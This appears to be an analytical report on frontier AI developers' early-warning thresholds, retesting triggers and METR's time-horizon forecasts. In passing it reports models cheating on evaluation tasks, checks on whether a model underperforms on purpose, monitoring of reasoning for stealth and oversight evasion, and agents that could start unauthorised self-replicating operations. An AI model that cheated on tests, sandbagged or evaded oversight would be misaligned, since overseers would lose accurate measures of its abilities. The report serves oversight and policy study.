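The second row is Anthropic's checkpoint for autonomous software work, from its May 2025 policy. Anthropic would treat a model as safely below both of its research-automation thresholds if the model could not do "a wide range" of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. A model would reach the lower threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up effective scaling. The checkpoint is much easier to test than either threshold, because a computer can check the answers to software tasks, while there is no standard test of whether a model can do a researcher's whole job.

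The checkpoint is rather imprecise, though. Going from two hours to eight takes two doublings, which is 14 months at a seven-month doubling time and eight months at a four-month one. Reasonable people could disagree about when a model reached the checkpoint by nearly the nine months that the whole buffer covers in the earlier example. The checkpoint's strongest requirement also lost some force almost immediately, because Anthropic adopted its third level of safeguards for Claude Opus 4 that same month for reasons related to biology. A model reaching the software checkpoint would then mostly have triggered an update and more tests.

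OpenAI considers its High level for AI self-improvement a danger in its own right as well as a step towards Critical, so the level is more than an early warning. OpenAI describes High by comparison with a human assistant, and Critical by superhuman research or a much faster pace of progress. These descriptions don't share a scale, so it is hard to estimate how many months separate the two levels, or whether OpenAI could finish its preparations in that time.

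A High rating also covers everything from a model that has just qualified to one that is nearly Critical. OpenAI ran into this problem with hacking ability. Sol's High rating gave little indication that Astra would be Critical, and the slowdown that followed suggests that some of the work High was supposed to prompt was unfinished. OpenAI could have the same problem with research automation, where Critical safeguards must cover development as well as release.

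### Google's alert thresholds

Google has used early warnings since its first framework. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) promised tests frequent enough to give notice before a model reached a critical level, and a mitigation plan for any model that triggered them. The post *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* gives the intended buffer as at least a sixfold increase in effective compute. Google would retest after a sixfold increase in training compute or three months of fine-tuning, according to *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* (Albergotti, 2024). If the buffer was only sixfold, a model could use up all of it between compute-triggered tests, leaving no time to prepare. Anthropic's plan was slightly better because it tested after every fourfold increase and had a sixfold buffer.

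The April 2026 framework has no such figure. Google now describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than critical levels, and says it may test more often or move the thresholds if progress is too fast for the buffer. The time this gap provides depends on how quickly time horizons double. If an alert threshold were set at 80% of the dangerous time horizon, models would reach the dangerous level about ten weeks later if horizons doubled every seven months, and 34 days later if they doubled every 105 days. METR's measurement alone usually takes one to two weeks. A threshold that close gives the developer time to check its result and perhaps switch on existing safeguards, but not to build new ones.

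For research automation, Google's September 2025 framework also allowed it to base the alert threshold on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, instead of on test scores. This would still work after the tests saturate. But Google defines its acceleration level by a speed-up that has already happened, so an alert set just below it would probably come only after a slightly smaller speed-up. A leading measure, such as the share of a research project that agents complete without help, would give more notice if Google could show that it predicts the speed-up.

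In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which mark a risk of significant but not severe harm. They were meant to help it spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner, according to an update to Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. Of the two levels so far, one covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness. If a model reaches the latter and the remaining risk from internal use is unacceptable, Google will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning during high-risk work.

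Tracked Capability Levels are easy to confuse with alert thresholds. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research group GovAI, reaching an alert threshold means that a model may be approaching a critical level, while reaching a Tracked Capability Level means that it poses a lesser danger that needs handling in itself. So the stealth level isn't really an early warning of research automation, because a model could speed up research a great deal without being any good at evading oversight. The reviewer welcomes the new levels but finds the stealth definition vague and can't tell which tests would show that a model had reached it. Google's judgement also gets little outside checking, since the company involves external experts only "as needed".

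### What happened when Google's models reached an alert

Several Gemini models have reached alert thresholds, though the documented cases concern weapons and hacking, not machine-learning research. By May 2026, earlier models in the Gemini 3 series had reached the threshold for cyber capability. For most risks, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) relies on Gemini 3.1 Pro's results, arguing that the new model is not materially more capable. For cyber, Google ran additional tests and concluded that the new model was still below the critical level. The alert therefore had a modest effect, leading Google to run tests it might otherwise have skipped.

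In August, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reported that another model had reached the alert threshold in both cyber and the weapons domain. Some of the experts who tried to misuse the model got accurate, actionable information for every step of both weapons scenarios that Google tested. Google still placed the model below the critical level, because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it explicitly to some of the details. It then released the model with updated safeguards. This looks like a reasonable use of an early warning, but the decision rested on a judgement about how much steering experts must need for a model to stay below the critical level, and outsiders have little to check that judgement against.

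Google found that Gemini 3.7 Flash did not reach the alert threshold for machine-learning research. The model could complete individual coding tasks but could not chain them into a full research workflow without human help. This result doesn't show how far below the threshold the model was, which a developer would want to know when forecasting the next model.

Google's next large model came closer to several thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyber and biological weapons and the Tracked Capability Level for stealth. Neither research-automation level was on that list. Google added safeguards, including a platform for monitoring agents and responding to their actions, and assessed more widely how far AI had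 automated its own research.

For cyber, the alert seems to have worked roughly as intended. At least five months passed between the first alert and the October report, and Google had some safeguards in place by then. That was enough notice if three months was enough to prepare the safeguards. The alert's contribution is less clear, because Google applies many safeguards before a model reaches any threshold.

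### How early warnings fail

A developer that guards against every error can end up with a warning so early that its staff learn to ignore it. Suppose it assumes that horizons double every 105 days, allows for measurement error as large as METR's, and so sets its threshold at about one-thirteenth of the dangerous level. If horizons in fact double every seven months, the warning will come 26 months before models reach that level. Every new frontier model in those two years will also exceed the threshold, and staff will learn less from each warning. Staff could come to ignore Google's cyber alerts in the same way if successive models keep triggering them and little changes as a result.

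One remedy is to attach light duties to a lower threshold and more burdensome ones to a higher threshold. Anthropic took a similar approach to testing in 2023, when it allowed for a simple multiple-choice test first and a thorough evaluation only if a model did well on it. Early security work suits a low threshold because starting it too soon does little harm. Pausing training too soon is more disruptive, and a developer that ties a pause to a very low threshold will be under great pressure to raise that threshold.

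The most common weakness in current designs is that a warning may lead only to more study. Google's 2025 framework allowed Google to respond with further assessments if a model reached an alert threshold but was still far from the critical level. Anthropic's 2025 checkpoint also led largely to more testing. Study is sensible when it is quick and might show that an expensive safeguard is unnecessary, but it uses up time the buffer was meant to provide. If the developer studies for three months before preparing for three months, the buffer at a four-month doubling time has to rise from a factor of 4.8 to a factor of 8. A careful study can also easily overrun, as Anthropic's biology trial did, finishing after stronger models had appeared. It would usually be better to start on the safeguards during the study and stop work on them if the result is reassuring.

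Developers can also redefine a threshold as their models approach it. In May 2025, a model reached Anthropic's lower research-automation threshold if it could automate the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed this sort of threshold. By July, its policy referred instead to replacing all of its researchers and engineers, or doubling the pace of progress. The 2025 policy already had a higher threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Anthropic's newer requirements on sabotage cover some of the same ground as the safety argument it had attached to the lower threshold. But a model that could do a junior researcher's job no longer crosses a research-automation threshold by doing so, and a sceptic will see a company raising the threshold just as its models were about to cross it.

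Google has also changed its list. The 2024 version had a separate autonomy domain, and a model reached its first level if it could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The 2026 framework has no separate autonomy level. Its nearest equivalent is the stealth level, which concerns a model's ability to undermine human control.

The developers do have reasons for making changes. Anthropic warned in 2023 that detailed definitions of higher levels "would almost certainly not stand the test of time", because nobody had yet built the systems in question. In 2025 it said it could not anticipate the right safeguards for models far beyond the current frontier. Flynn and colleagues write that Google sharpened its critical levels to single out the threats that warrant the strictest governance. Google allows itself to update an alert threshold to keep the buffer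 appropriate when a model has set off the alert while still far from the critical level. These reasons are good in principle, because a company that can't correct a badly placed threshold will waste effort on false alarms and may be slower to set more thresholds.

The buffer formula can help distinguish a justified correction to an early-warning threshold from an excuse. A developer can justify raising the threshold if it now tests more often, prepares safeguards faster, measures more accurately or has evidence that progress has slowed. It can also do so if it learns that the danger begins at a higher level than it thought. Faster progress is a reason to lower the threshold. To give outsiders something to check, a developer can publish which of these has changed and how its latest model scored against the old threshold.

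It also helps if revising a threshold takes the developer time and effort. Under the 2023 policy, if Anthropic paused training and then decided that a warning had been too cautious, it had to confirm that the model was not close to the dangerous level, write new tests, and get its board to approve an updated policy before resuming training. Google's 2026 framework allows the company to update an alert threshold as part of its response to a model that has just reached it, and doesn't require the company to stop in the meantime.

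## Choosing when to test again: compute triggers and calendar triggers

A developer can tell that a model has crossed an early-warning threshold only by running the tests, so it also needs a rule for when to run them again. The first frontier safety policies mostly combined two triggers. Under a compute trigger, staff test again once effective compute has grown by a set factor, which catches larger training runs. Under a calendar trigger, they test again after a set number of months, which catches improvements to a model that has not grown, such as further fine-tuning (extra training on selected examples), better tools and better prompting.

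A developer with only a calendar trigger could test in January, finish a much larger training run in March and not find out what the new model can do until July. With only a compute trigger, it could spend a year improving an existing model without having to test it again. Using both triggers closes these gaps if the developer can measure effective compute and finish each round of tests before the next is due, but both conditions have become harder to meet.

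### How the rules changed

Anthropic's compute trigger of September 2023 was a fourfold increase, and it applied even partway through a training run, as quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (Stein-Perlman, 2024). Three months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a tighter trigger. OpenAI would test whenever effective compute more than doubled or its researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. The framework set no calendar interval for tests, but a dedicated team was to send leadership and the board a monthly risk report, with early warnings where needed.

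Google DeepMind's sixfold trigger was the loosest, and Google presented it only as an aim. Google roughly estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large, so it could have doubled a model's size without reaching the trigger.

| Date | Developer | Compute trigger | Calendar trigger | Other triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic | 4x | 3 months | |
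| 2023 | OpenAI | More than 2x | Monthly risk report | Major algorithmic breakthrough |
| 2024 | Google DeepMind | 6x | 3 months of fine-tuning | |
| 2024 | Anthropic | 4x | 6 months of accumulated improvements after the main training | |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind | No fixed figure | "Regularly" | A model that may show an exceptional jump |
| 2025 | OpenAI | No fixed figure | No fixed figure | Each new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold |
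| 2026 | Anthropic | No fixed figure | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | A much more capable or riskier model |

Google dropped its figures for when to test again in February 2025, but it still defined an alert threshold as the point at which a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. Without a stated interval between tests, outsiders can't work out how far below the critical level the threshold should be.

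OpenAI now ties its tests mainly to deployments. Its 2025 framework covers every frontier model it plans to release, internal agents that substantially advance the frontier, and significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the safety report for its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European code of practice, or if a more capable model is due within a month. The last exemption avoids duplicate work, but it could leave an old report in place if the release is delayed.

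Anthropic's current interval applies to publishing Risk Reports, and its staff may test much more often. Each report covers Anthropic's models as of a cutoff date up to 30 days before publication. If reports come six months apart, a model that staff began using just after one report's cutoff date could wait about seven months for its first Risk Report. *Parv Mahajan's Shortform* welcomed the reports but objected to the six-month interval. Anthropic has a faster route for much riskier models, an off-cycle analysis of a single model, which answers a good part of this objection.

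### The dispute over six months

Anthropic lengthened its calendar trigger from three months to six in October 2024. The company said the three-month deadlines had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over more comprehensive tests and better methods. Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety commitments, called the new rule weaker but thought six months was fine for the time being.

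Stein-Perlman first objected to the wording. Anthropic would "routinely" make a preliminary assessment, in which staff checked whether six months had passed, or effective compute had grown fourfold, since the last comprehensive assessment. If so, they would do another. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the revision found the complaint contradictory, because on this reading the policy already provided for a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. Stein-Perlman replied that if staff made preliminary checks every two months, one might fall at 5.5 months, when nothing was due, and the next at 7.5 months, so the comprehensive assessment would not be triggered until then.

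Another participant thought the revision was meant to specify when comprehensive tests start. The old rule seemed to require Anthropic to finish each round within three months of finishing the last, which is awkward when it doesn't know how long testing will take. This was presumably why Anthropic recently missed a deadline by three days. A rule about start dates is easier to follow, but it lengthens the gap between results by however long the tests take.

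Stein-Perlman seems right about the wording, although he accepted that Anthropic surely intended a maximum of six months. The loophole matters less than the change from three months to six. If time horizons double every four months, that change allows 68% more growth between tests, while a delay from 6 to 7.5 months allows about 30% more.

The same revision removed the sixfold buffer. Anthropic said the science of evaluation was not mature enough for it to predict precisely how large a buffer it needed, and asked staff for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect the results. Its account of the science was fair. But a longer interval calls for a wider buffer, and readers no longer had a figure to check. Anthropic could have published a rough range and widened it when it lengthened the interval.

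Stein-Perlman's other objection has held up better. He argued that as models approach dangerous levels and progress speeds up, a developer should test the final model before release, rather than rely on having tested some model within the past six months and found it outside the buffer. He acknowledged that this would delay the release and give the company a reason to rush the tests.

### What the intervals allow

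If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a trigger set at a factor of k fires every

12 × ln(k) / ln(g) months

The rows below use three growth rates that Anthropic has published. The ninefold rate is its example of an ordinary year, and the 81-fold rate is its example of a year with twice the progress. The 35-fold rate is its 2024 estimate of average yearly growth from 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic calculated it by multiplying 4.2 for additional computation, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after the main training.

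| Yearly growth in effective compute | 2x trigger fires every | 4x trigger fires every | 6x trigger fires every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9x | 3.8 months | 7.6 months | 9.8 months |
| 35x | 2.3 months | 4.7 months | 6.0 months |
| 81x | 1.9 months | 3.8 months | 4.9 months |

With steady growth, the calendar trigger would have prompted most of Anthropic's tests. The fourfold compute trigger would fire within three months only if effective compute grew more than 256-fold a year (4 × 4 × 4 × 4), and within six months only if it grew more than 16-fold. The 35-fold estimate appears to exceed 16-fold. But according to Stein-Perlman, the 2024 trigger excluded improvements made after the main training, which reduces the estimate to about 12-fold. The compute trigger would then have fired every 6.7 months, slightly later than the calendar trigger.

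Growth isn't steady, so the compute trigger still mattered for a single run far larger than the last, which might begin the week after a scheduled test. A compute trigger also adjusts to faster progress without anyone revising the policy. If research automation raised yearly growth from ninefold to 81-fold, the trigger would require Anthropic to test every 3.8 months instead of every 7.6. A developer that kept to a six-month calendar would test after ninefold growth instead of threefold.

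The same weakness appears when the measure is the time horizon:

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Longest interval that keeps growth to 1.5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3x | 1.8x | 4.1 months |
| 4 months | 1.7x | 2.8x | 2.3 months |
| 105 days | 1.8x | 3.3x | 2.0 months |

Suppose a developer's best model has a horizon of eight hours in January. By July, its best model would have a horizon of about 14 hours at the seven-month doubling time, 23 hours at the four-month one, and 27 hours if horizons doubled every 105 days. A rise to 14 hours might be a modest surprise, but with a rise to 27 hours, the January verdict would be about a very different kind of model from July's.

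At a 105-day doubling time, even quarterly tests allow about as much growth between tests as six-monthly tests did at a seven-month doubling time. A developer could therefore commit to a maximum growth factor between tests, r, and use its latest estimate of the doubling time, D, to calculate the interval as D × log₂(r). The last column of the table uses this formula with r at 1.5. The developer would still have to notice the acceleration, which is harder if it tests rarely.

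### Why compute became a weaker trigger

Developers have to estimate effective compute because they can't measure it directly. Google calculated it from scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, training data and training computation, and adjusted for better algorithms. As Stein-Perlman pointed out, a developer in practice infers effective compute from benchmark scores, and the result is noisy. A company that measures a 3.5-fold increase may already have passed fourfold. If the benchmarks saturate, the estimate becomes less accurate at the same time as the models become more worrying.

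Changes in training have made the conversion harder. Developers have made heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding, to produce models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI reported in 2025 that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training than before, which let it release better models more often. A reinforcement learning run might add little to a model's total training computation and still greatly improve its work on long tasks. To count the run properly, the developer would need to know how much ordinary training would have produced the same gain, and for some skills no amount may be enough.

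OpenAI's response to the events of summer 2026 fits this change. In August the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. It also began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It was treating the start of a large reinforcement learning run as a separate decision, regardless of the multiple of effective compute the run might represent.

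A second difficulty is that developers can improve results without further training. Reasoning models often do better when they use more compute on a problem at run time, and a developer can set many copies to work on one project. These gains do not set off a trigger based on training compute. OpenAI anticipated a similar problem in a hypothetical case published with its first framework in 2023. Staff discover a much better prompting technique, revise their forecasts and conclude that the next model will reach the Critical level for hacking within six months. The discovery involves no increase in training compute, so the new forecast sets off an urgent review instead.

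A compute trigger can leave out a large part of a model's improvement. Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold yearly growth in effective compute included a threefold gain from improvements made after the main training. The threefold figure was an informal guess, but it was larger than the 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms. If it rose to ninefold and nothing else changed, total effective compute would grow about 106-fold a year. Anthropic's 2024 compute trigger would still fire every 6.7 months, because it did not count gains made after the main training. By the six-month calendar test, total effective compute would have grown about tenfold, compared with sixfold before. METR later found that extra computation did not cause Anthropic's 2026 speed-up, which suggests that the problem is not just theoretical.

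A trigger based only on raw computation would be far too slow to serve as the main rule. In Anthropic's example of an ordinary year, raw computation grows threefold, so a fourfold trigger would take about 15 months to fire. Outsiders could check such a trigger more easily, because chips and electricity leave records. Raw computation is more useful for planning, because a developer knows roughly how large a run will be before it starts and can schedule tests of partly trained versions without any results to go on.

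### Less time for each test

Frequent testing does little good if staff can't finish a serious test in the time they have. In April 2025, The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relayed a Financial Times report that testers had six months with GPT-4 and only days with o3. People involved said testing had become less thorough and had too few resources, and sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI had also committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but had reportedly run them only on older, less capable models. These tests require custom data, fine-tuning and outside experts.

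OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation probably explains part of the fall in testing time from six months to a few days, and GPT-4's testers had much less experience with such tests. But a few days is not enough even for METR's usual time-horizon measurement, let alone a laboratory trial with human participants, so a developer has to leave out some of the most informative tests.

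Testers can gain time by starting on a checkpoint, a version of the model saved before training is complete. The Decoder reported that a former OpenAI technical employee called this bad practice because the company keeps developing the model afterwards, and that OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. If so, the practice is a reasonable compromise, and the company can support its claim by repeating its quicker tests on the finished model and comparing the scores.

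OpenAI has since seemed more willing to wait. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that stronger safety requirements are slowing the company's releases, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it has held back. Waiting for better safeguards removes some of the reason to hurry testers, though it isn't quite the same as giving them more time.

OpenAI has dealt with the shortage of time mainly by dividing its tests into automated ones and more demanding ones. Under its 2025 framework, every covered model goes through automated tests before deployment. If the results are worrying or unclear, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", such as an attempt by experts to misuse the model or a laboratory study. This is better than Anthropic's 2023 choice between frequent tests and thorough ones, because OpenAI can run the automated tests often and keep its experts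 for the hard cases. It depends on the automated tests being sensitive enough to show when an expert should take a closer look, which OpenAI promises to check with periodic deep dives.

### Testing each new model

The most direct alternative to both triggers is to test every new model before release. The developer then doesn't need to know whether an improvement came from more computation, a better algorithm or a new form of reinforcement learning. For example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows that the company issued its warning within days of testing Astra internally. If OpenAI had tested Sol in June and waited six months to test again, the warning would have come in December, about three months after it released Astra.

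By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before external release. Tying reviews to these decisions rather than to a calendar prevents the developer from relying on an old result. The reviews also come when the developer can still easily limit access.

But it isn't always clear what counts as a new model. A developer may train one model more or less continuously, or connect it to better tools without changing the model itself. To limit the work, companies tend to reserve the full process for models that seem much more capable. OpenAI's framework covers internal agents that represent a "substantial increase in the capability frontier", and Anthropic's off-cycle rule for public releases applies to models "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. Developers have to test a model at least roughly to learn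 whether it meets such a threshold. The practical solution is to run the quick tests on every model that staff will use for real work, and the full set on any that scores higher than expected.

Testing every internal model also takes time. A company that produced ten in a year and spent two weeks on each would need 20 weeks for testing, not counting any work to improve the tests. Its staff could end up in the position Anthropic complained of in 2024. A fixed schedule makes it easier to set aside time for better methods.

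A fixed schedule is also easier for outsiders to enforce. Anyone with the dates can see that a company tested late, as Anthropic did by three days, but the public usually can't tell that a new internal model exists, let alone whether anyone has tested it. So a developer that tests each new model should still set a maximum interval between tests. Scheduled tests would also cover slow gains from tools and prompting that the company doesn't count as a new model.

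Anthropic's current policy comes fairly close to this combination, but its off-cycle rule for internal models allows delay. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose significantly greater sabotage or research-automation risks than any it has publicly analysed. The policy sets no deadline for that determination, so a slow assessment also delays publication. Anthropic could fix this by counting the 30 days from the day its staff first get access to the model.

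## Forecasting the next model from the trend

Tests measure only models that already exist. To judge its next model, a developer needs to estimate how fast its models are improving and roughly how wrong that estimate could be. METR published a detailed forecast of this kind in November 2025, when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and projected how capable OpenAI's models could become by April 2026. The accuracy of that forecast can now be checked.

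### Measuring the starting point

The forecast grew out of METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025. METR concluded that research automation and rogue replication were very unlikely unless progress jumped well above the trend, OpenAI changed the model's architecture, or OpenAI gave the model much more freedom to act. METR also had an AI monitor review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions meant to show whether the results were misleading. These checks matter because if a model hides some of its ability, the whole forecast will be too low.

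The November forecast started from Codex-Max's 50% horizon, which METR had measured on 170 tasks as 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 75 to 350 minutes.

METR then checked whether the Codex-Max estimate was on trend. It had already fitted two trends, one with horizons doubling every seven months and a more recent one with horizons doubling every four. The estimate fell between the two predictions and was statistically compatible with both. In a year, the slow trend multiplies horizons by 3.3 and the fast one by 8, so "on trend" is a fairly easy test to pass. The estimate was also only 18% above GPT-5's after 15 weeks, which taken alone would imply a doubling time of about 14 months. METR was right not to call this a slowdown, because two neighbouring models are too few to show a growth rate. The check could have revealed a very large jump, but it would have missed a modest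 break in the trend.

METR also looked for ways it might have underestimated the model. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting successful cheating as success raised it to about 3 hours 50 minutes. Doing both gave 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper limit of 17.4 hours. METR considered even that upper limit far from concerning for the model itself, but it is less reassuring as the starting point of a forecast, because one doubling gives almost 35 hours.

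There were good reasons to prefer the lower figure. Staff had looked for faults only in failed runs, which biases the correction upwards, and they judged the disqualified runs to be clear cheating. Codex-Max also failed all five attempts at each of two programming projects that METR thought would take a skilled person more than 20 hours.

### Projecting six months ahead

The projection itself had four steps:

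1. METR resampled its own results many times, drawing groups of similar tasks, then tasks, then attempts. This method, called a bootstrap, shows how much an estimate depends on the particular tasks in the test. Each sample gave a horizon for Codex-Max and a growth rate for OpenAI's models over the past few years.
2. It moved the starting date back by 60 days, in case OpenAI had been using a similarly capable model internally for some time before releasing this one.
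3. It extended each sample's trend forward at that sample's own growth rate.
4. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the results, the value that only one sample in 40 exceeded.

Extending the trend gave METR an upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. METR thought most other reasonable ways of extending it would give less than 20 hours, and used 20 hours as its final, more conservative ceiling.

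A simple calculation roughly reproduces the central projection. April was about five months away, and the 60-day shift adds two more, so the horizon has about seven months to grow. The table projects that growth from both METR's best estimate and the top of its confidence interval.

| Doubling time | April 2026, starting from 2h 42m | April 2026, starting from 5h 50m |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5h 24m | 11h 40m |
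| 4 months | 9h | 19h 37m |
| 105 days | 11h | 23h 49m |

METR's upper bound is far above the central projection of 5 hours 24 minutes, mostly because the present model might already be much better than its measured result. With a seven-month doubling time, starting from the top of the present model's interval gives 11 hours 40 minutes, before allowing for any error in the growth rate. Faster growth in some of the samples would account for the rest of the gap.

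The table also shows how much the upper bound depended on the period METR used to estimate growth. If the right doubling time had been four months, measurement error alone would have put the upper bound close to 20 hours, and at 105 days the bound would have exceeded METR's ceiling. The bootstrap accounts well for uncertainty about which tasks were in the test, but it can't show which past period best predicts growth over the next six months. METR acknowledged that it wanted to consider a wider range of uncertainties in future.

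The forecast also relied on several assurances from OpenAI. The company said that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. It also said the results fitted the growth in effective training compute. METR chose the 60-day shift before hearing from OpenAI about it, and later received confidential information that made it more confident in the 20-hour ceiling. An outsider can't tell whether 60 days was generous. The shift adds about 22% to the projected horizon at a seven-month doubling time and 41% at a four-month one, so a much longer internal lead would raise the projection substantially.

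The largest assumption was that the trend would hold. The 97.5% figure applies only if nothing breaks the trend, as an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power might.

### From a time horizon to a level of danger

A horizon of 13 or even 20 hours is only reassuring if dangerous work requires a longer one. For research automation, the level METR considered dangerous was speeding up AI researchers by more than ten times. People would have to spend less than a tenth of their former time on the work. METR thought that, at least in some areas, reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code already takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, so a tenfold speed-up would require agents reliable enough to work with very little checking.

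METR expected that in April the 80% horizon would still be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, or three to five hours at the upper bounds, so agents would fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks. Rogue replication would require even more reliability, because the model would have to handle complex operations while fraud teams and police tried to stop it.

METR also expected agents to do worse in real work than on its tests. Agents that could solve many hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they thought the tools made them faster.

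These are good arguments that 20 hours was too low to be dangerous, but METR didn't say what horizon would be high enough. If OpenAI were at the 20-hour ceiling, it would be one doubling away from a danger threshold of 40 hours and three doublings away from one of 167 hours, about a month of human work. At a four-month doubling time, anyone planning safeguards would have four months in the first case and about a year in the second.

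Nobody has a simple way to convert time horizons into research speed. Thomas Kwa writes in a METR note on the measure's limits (2026) that a conversion would require detailed records of how long people spend prompting an AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* now gives more weight to how much AI speeds up coding than to time horizons, partly because it is clearer how large a speed-up would correspond to an automated coder, though it concedes that time horizons are easier to measure.

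### Checking the forecast

By April 2026, METR had added three newer OpenAI models to its public dashboard and moved to its larger task suite, on which Codex-Max scored higher than before.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 3h 57m |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6h 34m |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6h 30m |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5h 42m |
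| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 11h 59m |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | March 2026 | 5h 50m |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (Anthropic) | April 2026 | At least 16h |

OpenAI's measured models stayed well below the bound of 13 hours 25 minutes, with the best reaching about half of it. The new tasks raised the Codex-Max estimate by 46%, and raising the bound by the same proportion would put it at almost 20 hours, three times the best OpenAI score. In March 2026, METR also corrected an error that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Some of the earlier figures in the table may therefore be a little high, and correcting them would widen the margin.

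The central projection was also close. On the new tasks, a seven-month doubling time would have taken OpenAI's public models from 3 hours 57 minutes in November to about 6 hours 29 minutes in mid-April. The best measured model scored 6 hours 34 minutes. A four-month doubling time would have predicted more than nine hours. The match is partly luck, since the errors are about a factor of two in each direction. The best score also dates from December, and scores did not improve after that.

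One successful forecast is also weak evidence for the method. A correct 97.5% bound should hold 39 times out of 40, but a method whose bounds held only 70% of the time would probably have passed this test too. METR would need to publish many such forecasts before anyone could tell the two methods apart.

The check also covers only models that METR measured, while the forecast was about the best model OpenAI might have, including internal ones. METR had not measured GPT-5.5 when it updated its dashboard in May. If OpenAI kept models for about 60 days before release, a better test of the April bound would be GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in June. But that result is inconclusive because it depends on how cheating is counted. METR estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, which is below the original bound. The estimate was 71 hours if METR discarded the cheating runs and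 more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success, both far above the bound.

METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. This was a reasonable way to judge Sol, since a trend built up over years is better evidence than one broken measurement. But METR can't use that conclusion to show that the trend held, because it partly assumed the trend would hold in order to reach it.

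The result is different for Anthropic's models. Opus 4.6 came within an hour and a half of the original bound in February, and the early version of Mythos Preview exceeded it in April, although METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It is unclear whether Mythos would have exceeded a bound calculated on the new tasks. Switching to the new tasks raised Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 11% and GPT-5's by 55%, so the equivalent bound could be from about 15 to 21 hours.

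The figure for Opus 4.6 is also uncertain. Understanding AI notes that its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's estimate fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR used only tasks it had never made public. Most of the gap came from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well, which shows how much a few tasks can change an estimate near the top of the test's range. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thought the scores seemed legitimate.

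METR's forecast used OpenAI's growth rate and made no claim about Anthropic, so none of this counts against it. But it was a mistake to read the forecast as a limit on the whole industry. A developer might reasonably use its own trend to judge its next model, but a government estimating when society will face a dangerous model needs the trend of whichever developer is ahead.

METR's descriptions of what agents would still be unable to do have proved less accurate than its numerical forecast. It said agents would probably still fail more than half the time at tasks of more than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. But METR's *Progress Report March–June* (2026) stated that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, work that would take people weeks. Such tasks suit agents unusually well because a computer can easily check progress.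 METR still found the agents much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth, and its broader prediction about rogue replication seems to have held. In February and March, internal agents at four companies plausibly could have started a small unauthorised operation, but they could not have kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

### How fast is the trend?

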